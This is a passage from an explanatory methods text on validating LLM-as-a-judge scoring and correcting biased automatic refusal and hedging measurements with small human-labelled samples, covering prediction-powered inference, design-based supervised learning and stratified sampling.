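If researchers can see the probability that the judge assigns to each score, they can average the scores weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a judge rates two responses from 0 to 4. It gives the first a 60% probability of scoring 2 and a 40% probability of scoring 3, and for the second those probabilities are 95% and 5%. The most likely score is 2 in both cases, but the weighted averages are 2.4 and 2.05.

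Researchers can also show the judge two responses at a time and ask which one hedges more. A statistical model then turns the comparisons into scores. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the judge picks response *i* over response *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A set of 1,000 responses has 499,500 possible pairs, so researchers normally compare only a sample. They should also present each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever response comes first.

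A third approach is to train a smaller model on human scores, as Tao and colleagues did for perceived confidence. This requires more labels at the start, but the model then learns how people use the scale.

All of these methods can give finer scores, but they can't correct a judge that measures the wrong construct. If a judge scores politeness as hedging, a weighted average of its scores will only be a finer measure of politeness. Comparisons also score responses only relative to one another, so they can't show whether the least hedged response contains any hedging unless people label some of the responses.

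### How to validate a judge

Many guides tell researchers to compare a judge's labels with human ones, report an F1 score and kappa, and consider the judge validated. Pita criticises this practice because it tests only agreement. Agreement with people is convergent evidence, which is only one of the six kinds described earlier. Researchers can learn much more from a set of human labels if they plan the comparison carefully.

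A prompt should be tested on labels that played no part in writing it. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers test them on 100 labelled responses. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will appear about 87% accurate by luck alone. Testing the chosen prompt on new responses removes this advantage. In the verbosity experiment, two versions of the judge had the same error on the ten responses used to revise their rubrics, but their average squared errors on 75 new responses were 0.81 and 0.61.

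A kappa of 0.6 might be excellent for a judge if trained annotators reach 0.6 on the same construct, and poor if they reach 0.9. For a like-for-like comparison, the judge's agreement with individual annotators should be set against those annotators' agreement with each other. The judge's agreement with settled labels is a different quantity, as the study of toxic-protein requests showed.

Researchers should measure a judge's errors separately for each model, because a judge can be accurate on average but badly wrong about one model, as the earlier refusal classifiers showed. A small sample can miss this. If a judge mislabels 10% of model A's responses and 20% of model B's, a sample of 50 responses from each gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −4 to 24 percentage points. With 200 from each, the interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points, enough to show that the error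 rates differ. Researchers should also record the direction of the errors, because missed hedges and false hedges distort the comparison in opposite ways.

Researchers can test a hedging score by changing one property of a response at a time. If they make the response more polite or twice as long without changing how much doubt it expresses, the score should stay the same. If they add doubt while keeping the length and politeness constant, the score should rise. These discriminant checks work even on unlabelled responses, as long as people confirm that each edit changed only the intended property.

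The alternative annotator test formally decides whether a judge can replace human annotators by comparing it with each of them. It needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same responses. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have labelled 100 responses as hedged or unhedged. The researchers first set Anna's labels aside and check, for each response, whether she or the judge agrees better with Ben and Carla. If Anna and the judge tie, the response counts in favour of both.

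Suppose the judge does better on 10 responses, Anna does better on 8, and they tie on 82. The judge then does at least as well as Anna on 92% of responses, and she does at least as well as the judge on 90%. A significance test checks whether the judge's share is higher than Anna's minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost, such as 10 percentage points. The researchers repeat this for Ben and Carla, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

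The test holds people and the judge to the same standard and requires only a modest number of labels, but it can pass a useless judge when one label is rare. Suppose only 5 of the 100 responses are hedged, all three annotators find every one, and the judge labels everything as unhedged. Anna does better on 5 responses, and she and the judge tie on the other 95. The judge's share is 95% and Anna's is 100%, a gap well within the allowance. With these numbers, the judge would pass the significance test against all three people.

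Researchers can avoid this by including enough hedged responses in the sample and reporting the judge's recall, and a smaller allowance would also help. The test also depends on the quality of the annotators. If they are careless, the judge only has to match careless people, and if they all mistake politeness for doubt, a judge that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that follows the codebook.

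### When people and models share a mistake

This last weakness raises the question of whether human labels should be the standard. In Pita's speed-dating example, human raters and ChatGPT read transcripts of dates and judged how attracted the participants were to each other. Their ratings correlated with each other at between 0.21 and 0.35, but neither set correlated at more than about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it was weakly linked to attraction.

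Anyone who validated ChatGPT against the human ratings would have counted the shared mistake in its favour. The unstable human ratings described earlier are a separate weakness because they limit how closely any judge can agree with people. Critics of human benchmarks conclude that agreement with people is an unsound test of a judge.

The objection matters more for some constructs than for others. The raters in the speed-dating study were inferring something outside the text, and researchers could check their ratings against an outcome. If researchers want to know how confident a response sounds to readers, they are measuring readers' reactions, and people can't all be wrong about those in the same way. Judging whether a response hedges under a detailed codebook falls between these cases. Annotators can misapply the rules, but someone can check their labels against the text and the codebook.

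One proposal for checking a model's labels without human labels is to test whether they contain enough information to rebuild the text. A judge model labels a response, a second model writes a new response from the labels alone, and a program measures how similar the two responses are. If the labels are random or leave out something important, the new response should be noticeably different from the original.

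Reconstruction could expose labels that carry little information, and it is easy to repeat, but it can miss errors that the two models share. Suppose the judge misreads "You may park here on Sundays" as expressing doubt and labels it "parking on Sundays, mild doubt". The second model, reconstructing the sentence from that label, might write "You may be able to park here on Sundays", which is very close to the original. Given the correct label, "parking on Sundays, permission, no doubt", it might write "Sunday parking is allowed", which shares fewer words with the original. The wrong label could therefore get the better score.

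Using models from different developers would make identical mistakes less likely, but they learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same associations. Labels can also produce a better reconstruction by including details that aren't part of the construct. For example, adding a word count would probably improve the match to the original without making the hedging label more accurate.

An outcome outside the text is a better check where one exists. For perceived hedging, researchers could give people responses with different scores and record whether they rely on each answer, as Rathi and colleagues did. If the judge's scores predict reliance better than the number of hedge words does, the scores reflect something about how doubtful a response sounds that the word count does not.

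## Correcting a large automatic measurement with a small human-labelled sample

Automatic labels are cheap but often biased, and careful human labels are too expensive to collect for every output. Researchers can combine the two by having people label a random sample of the outputs. They can then use the average difference between the human and automatic labels in that sample to estimate the error in the automatic average and correct it for the whole collection. This works even when the automatic measure is poor, though it then saves little human work.

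### Bias squared plus variance

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value if researchers repeated the study many times. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic error described earlier, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. The square root of the mean squared error (root error) is easier to read because it is in the original units.

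The phrase list that Quan and colleagues tested flagged 28.5% of 200 responses as refusals, while people flagged 47%. If we treat the human labels as correct for now, the list's bias was −18.5 percentage points. Suppose it had the same bias on a million responses. If people labelled a random sample of *n* of them, the refusal rate in that sample would be an estimate with no bias and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true refusal rate.

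| Measurement | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 keyword matches | −18.5 | 0.05 | 18.5 |
| 8 human labels | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 100 human labels | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 human labels | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

By this standard, eight human labels estimate the refusal rate better than a million keyword matches. Eight labels are too few to rely on, since they can only give multiples of 12.5%, but the comparison shows how little a huge sample helps when most of the error is bias. The bias is itself an estimate from 200 responses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 25 points. It would take 17 human labels to estimate the rate better than the keyword list if the bias were at the low end of that interval, and 5 if it were at the high end.

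If the list had a bias of only two percentage points, it would estimate the rate better than 600 human labels. But researchers can't know that the bias is so small until people have labelled some of the responses.

### When a biased count still finds a difference

Researchers may only want to know whether a refusal rate changed, for example after they rewrote a model's instructions. The list found 53 of 94 refusals (56.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 106 other responses (3.8%). If those error rates stay the same, every true difference shrinks by the same factor:

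reported difference = (0.564 − 0.038) × true difference

If the model refuses 40% of requests under the old instructions and 50% under the new ones, the refusal rates measured with the list will be about 24.8% and 30.1%. The measured increase is 5.3 points instead of 10, but it is still in the right direction.

To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 human labels for each set of instructions. With the list, they would need about 1,100 responses for each set, but a program can process those in seconds. So if the error rates are constant, the list is the better tool for this question.

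The assumption is risky because error rates can differ greatly between models and even between sets of prompts. Suppose the new instructions leave the true refusal rate at 40% but make the refusals blunter, so that the list finds 75% of them. The reported rate would rise by 7.4 points, more than it did when the true rate changed by 10 points.

### Adding the average error back

For any collection of outputs, the average human label equals the average automatic label plus the average difference between the two. Researchers know the automatic average for the whole collection and can estimate the average difference from a random sample:

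corrected estimate = *A* + *D*

Here *A* is the automatic average over all outputs, and *D* is the average of (human label − automatic label) over the labelled sample.

Suppose the phrase list flags 30% of 20,000 responses, and the 200 labelled responses are a random sample of the same kind of response. Each of the 41 missed refusals has a difference of +1, each of the four false alarms has −1, and the other 155 responses have 0. *D* is therefore (41 − 4)/200, or 18.5 points, and the corrected refusal rate is 48.5%.

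The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two averages:

standard error = √(*s*²/*n* + *v*/*N*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of labelled responses, *N* is the size of the collection, *s*² is the variance of the differences (0.191 here) and *v* is the variance of the automatic labels (0.21). The standard error is 3.1 points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 47% with a standard error of 3.5 points.

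Without the list, researchers would need about 260 human labels to get down to 3.1 points, so the 20,000 automatic labels reduce the uncertainty only as much as about 60 more human labels would. Running the list on a million responses would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from *D*.

A more accurate proxy saves more human labelling. The SORRY-Bench judge was wrong on only 10% of the same 200 responses. Correcting its average gives a standard error of 2.3 points, which would take about 490 human labels without the judge. A phrase list can sometimes be as accurate. Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses to XSTest prompts. But they left out responses on which their annotators disagreed, so the list would probably make more mistakes on the full set.

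### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this correction into a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. They note that the version for averages is the difference estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics. Their method also works for medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and it makes no assumptions about how the machine produced its predictions.

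The basic version can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If a program flagged 30% of responses at random, its flags would add only noise, and correcting its average would give a standard error of about 4.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the automatic labels a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = *H* + λ × (*A* − *a*)

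*H* is the average human label in the sample, *a* is the average automatic label in the same sample, and *A* is the automatic average over the whole collection. A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 gives the human average alone. The method uses the weight that minimises the variance. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that, with the best weight, the confidence interval is at least as narrow as the one from human labels alone. This guarantee holds for large samples, but the estimated weight may be inaccurate when there are few labels.

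For yes-or-no labels and a large collection, the best weight is about the share of flagged responses that are refusals minus the share of unflagged responses that are refusals. For the phrase list, this is 53/57 − 41/143, or about 0.64. The share of responses that the list flagged was 1.5 percentage points higher in the whole collection than in the sample, so the estimate rises by 0.64 × 1.5, or about one point, from 47% to 48.0%.

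The table applies both versions to the three detectors from the protein study. It assumes 200 human labels and 20,000 automatic ones.

| Detector | Share of labels that were wrong | Standard error, basic | Standard error, weighted | Human labels needed to match the weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 200 |
| Phrase list | 22.5% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 300 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 10% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 550 |
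| GPT-4o | 6% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 870 |

After correction, every detector in the table gives an estimate that is right on average. This makes the LLM hacking described earlier harder, but researchers could still compute several corrected results and report only the most convenient one.

### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers don't always want to give every response the same chance of being labelled. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed design-based supervised learning, which allows unequal chances as long as the researchers know them. For each response, it calculates

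*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π) × (*y* − *g*)

- *g* is a prediction of the human label, based on the automatic label and any other useful information, such as the topic.
- *R* is 1 if a person labelled the response and 0 otherwise.
- π is the probability with which the researchers selected that response for labelling.
- *y* is the human label, which matters only when *R* is 1.

Suppose a response is a refusal, so *y* is 1, but the prediction is 0.3. The researchers select such responses for labelling with a probability of 1%. If nobody labels this one, its value is 0.3. If somebody does, its value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.01, or 70.3. That makes no sense as a label for one response, but the average over both possibilities is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 70.3 = 1, the correct label. The average is correct whatever the prediction was, so a bad prediction makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

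Averaging these values over all responses gives the corrected rate. Researchers can also use them in a regression instead of human labels, for example to test whether refusals depend on the topic or length of the request.

Egami and colleagues learn the prediction rule from the human labels. They split the data into several parts and predict each part with a rule learned from the others. If they didn't, the rule would fit the labelled responses better than the rest, and the correction would be too small. The same problem arises if researchers read the 200 labelled responses, add the missing phrases to their list and then use the same 200 to correct the list's count.

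### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets that already had human labels, so they could hide most of the labels and compare each estimate with the full set. For 17 of the datasets, they used the language model Flan-UL2 to estimate how common each category was and 100 human labels to correct the estimates. The table shows five of these datasets, with errors in percentage points averaged over the categories.

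| Task | Model's accuracy | Uncorrected intervals that contained the true value | Root error, uncorrected | Root error, 100 human labels alone | Root error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Figurative language | 64.0% | 41.2% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 17.4% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

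A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals contained it far less often, while 94% to 96% of the corrected ones contained it on these tasks. The correction saved only a modest amount of human work. It was equivalent to about 35 extra human labels on misinformation and about four on toxicity. Each collection had only about 500 texts, which also limited what the automatic labels could add.

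On emotion, the uncorrected estimate had the smallest error, by a slight margin, because its bias was only 2.0 points. But its published interval would have excluded the true value a third of the time.

The remaining dataset contained 10,000 bills from the US Congress. The researchers used a regression to relate whether a bill concerned the economy to traits of its sponsor. When GPT-3 labelled the bills without examples, its accuracy was 68%, and correction reduced the error by 14% compared with using human labels alone. When GPT-3 saw five examples first, the reduction was 31%.

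In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets, using labels from four models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both methods gave better regression estimates than expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning did better than prediction-powered inference. But on a dataset about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than expert labels alone, however many expert labels were used. The researchers ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause.

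They also found that the methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, although Egami and colleagues got good results with 100. The difference may come from the task, since estimating five regression coefficients takes more labels than estimating a single rate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with an older method from medicine, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. This one estimates a detector's error rates and works backwards from the reported rate to the true one. For the phrase list, the calculation is

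(0.30 − 0.038) / (0.564 − 0.038) = 49.9%

The answer is plausible, but dividing by 0.526 nearly doubles any sampling error in the numerator. The standard error is about 5 points, which is larger than it would be using the 200 human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the basic version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the detector is perfect.

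They also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to correct those judgments. The table shows the average width of the 90% confidence intervals for the share of votes that Claude won.

| Method | Interval width (points) |
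|---|---|
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

In some cases, the intervals for the uncorrected judges never contained the true share. But 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 per comparison, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have saved no human work. In theory, the best weight should never give wider intervals than human labels alone, so part of the excess width may come from estimating the weight from so few votes.

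### Sampling for rare behaviours

When a behaviour is rare, a simple random sample contains few examples of it. Researchers can label a larger share of the responses that the proxy flags and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

*CompOrca* (2026) labels 4.23 million training examples by whether the response complies with the request, and 1.28% of the responses do not. Judged against these labels, the WildGuard classifier finds 96.8% of the noncompliant responses, but only 19.5% of the responses it flags are noncompliant. In 100,000 responses, these rates would give roughly the following numbers.

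| | Responses | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,350 | 1,239 |
| Not flagged | 93,650 | 41 |

Suppose researchers can collect 1,000 human labels. At a noncompliance rate of 1.28%, a simple random sample would contain about 13 noncompliant responses and give a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. Using the classifier to correct the estimate would reduce the standard error only to about 0.32 points. If the researchers instead label 500 flagged responses and 500 unflagged ones, they should find about 98 noncompliant responses, and the standard error falls to 0.14 points. A simple random sample would need more than 6,000 labels to reach the same precision.

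The researchers must then weight the labels, because they selected each flagged response with a probability of 7.9% and each unflagged one with a probability of 0.53%. Each labelled response therefore represents about 13 responses if it was flagged and about 187 if it was not. Without the weights, they would report a rate of 9.8%.

The unflagged group still needs many labels. The 500 labelled responses from this group will most likely include no noncompliant ones, in which case the usual formula would give exactly zero misses. But finding none in 500 is compatible with a noncompliance rate of up to 0.6%, or about 560 missed cases in the whole group. Researchers should report that upper limit unless they already know that the classifier misses very little.

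This plan works badly if the proxy misses most cases. Phrase lists and some of the other classifiers in *CompOrca* found between 0.4% and 17% of the responses that people labelled noncompliant. If a detector finds 17% of the noncompliant responses and flags few responses overall, the half-and-half plan would give a standard error of about 0.46 points, which is larger than a simple random sample would give.

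Like the earlier check of Gemma-3-4B, some published checks cover only flagged responses, so they can't measure recall. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), for example, the researchers read all 67 responses that a filter had flagged in one set and confirmed 63 as refusals.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a check of both flagged and unflagged responses, a design used because a simple random sample would have contained too few refusals. Reviewers read 504 responses. One reviewer confirmed all 168 flagged refusals and found three more among the 336 unflagged responses, for a recall of 98.2%. This is only the recall within the sample. If the filter flagged only 5% of the full collection and the error rate among unflagged responses were the same, it would miss 85 refusals for every 500 it found, and its recall would be about 85%.

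### What the correction depends on

The human-labelled sample must be random, and every response must have some chance of being selected. If researchers label whatever looks interesting, or only English responses, the correction accounts only for the errors on those responses. Labelling more responses this way doesn't fix the problem. Researchers should also record the selection probabilities when they draw the sample, because they may not be able to reconstruct them later.

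To compare models, researchers need enough labels for each one, because a sample that mixes models can't correct errors that differ between them. In the earlier example, a phrase list reported refusal rates of 45% and 20% for two models that each refused half of all requests. Separate corrections would add 5 points to the first rate and 30 to the second, bringing both to 50%.

Correcting each model's measurement separately takes many human labels. The table shows how many are needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, assuming the error rates from the protein study and a large collection of automatic labels.

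| Method | Human labels per model |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,560 |
| Phrase list, basic correction | 1,200 |
| SORRY-Bench judge, basic correction | 620 |

Quan and colleagues spread their 200 labels over 32 models. The full set is enough to choose a detector, but about six labels per model are far too few to correct each model's refusal rate.

A correction also goes out of date when the model changes. If an update made refusals less direct, so that the phrase list flagged 20% of responses while the true rate stayed at 47%, adding the old correction of 18.5 points would give an estimate of only 38.5%. Egami and colleagues exclude such cases from their method, which requires all the texts to be available when people label them, and Chen and colleagues leave them to future work. Researchers should label a new sample after each update.

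Changing the judge does not require new human labels, because the responses stay the same. Researchers only need to run the new judge on the whole collection, including the labelled sample, and recalculate the correction.

The correction moves the automatic average towards whatever the human labels measure. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, the reviewers counted a request for clarification as a refusal because it didn't complete the task. Someone who considers such requests helpful would count fewer refusals, and correcting towards these labels wouldn't produce their lower rate.

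### When the human labels are noisy

The methods described so far treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which two people label a random sample and an expert settles only some of those cases. It applies the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the two annotators' labels, then using the corrected labels to correct the automatic ones.

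Suppose two annotators label 2,000 of 20,000 responses, and their labels give a hedging rate of 40%. An expert reviews a random 300 of the 2,000 and finds a rate five points higher than the annotators did on the same responses. The first correction raises the sample's rate to 45%, and the second extends that result to the full collection. The full method also uses the annotators' labels to predict the expert's decision on each response, so the responses the expert never saw still contribute information.

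Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated collections of 50,000 items by estimating how strongly the label depended on one feature of the items, where the true coefficient was 1. Two annotators labelled 10% of the items, and an expert reviewed 10% to 25% of those. Correcting towards the annotators' majority vote gave estimates that were at least 0.41 too low, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The annotators tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so combining their votes didn't remove the errors.

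Using only the expert's decisions also removes the bias, but it discards the other human labels. The double correction had 17% less error than this method in the easiest simulation, 10% less in a more realistic one and about 1% less in the hardest. In the hardest, the annotators were so unreliable that their labels were little help in predicting the expert's decisions.

The majority vote did better on the overall rate than on the coefficient. Its average bias was below one point in all three simulations, but the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 82%, 57% and 43% of the time. This is probably because each simulated group of annotators was a little too strict or too lenient, and these errors cancelled across groups but not within any one group. A real study has only one group, so researchers can't count on the same cancellation.

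The results were similar on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that people had rated for personal attacks. The double correction reduced the error by about 15% compared with using expert decisions alone. The "expert" was a statistical summary of ratings from a separate group of crowdworkers, so the test shows that the method can recover that group's view, which may differ from a trained expert's.

Based on their simulations, Chew and Williams suggest having two annotators label 10% to 20% of the collection and an expert review 10% to 25% of those labels, with more reviews where the annotators disagree. The expert should also review some cases where the annotators agree, since both can make the same mistake. For 20,000 responses, this means two people label at least 2,000 and an expert reviews at least 200 of those, which is more human labelling than most of the studies in earlier sections had.

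The method still assumes that the expert's decisions are right. If the expert treats polite softening as doubt, both corrections will move the hedging rate towards the wrong value.
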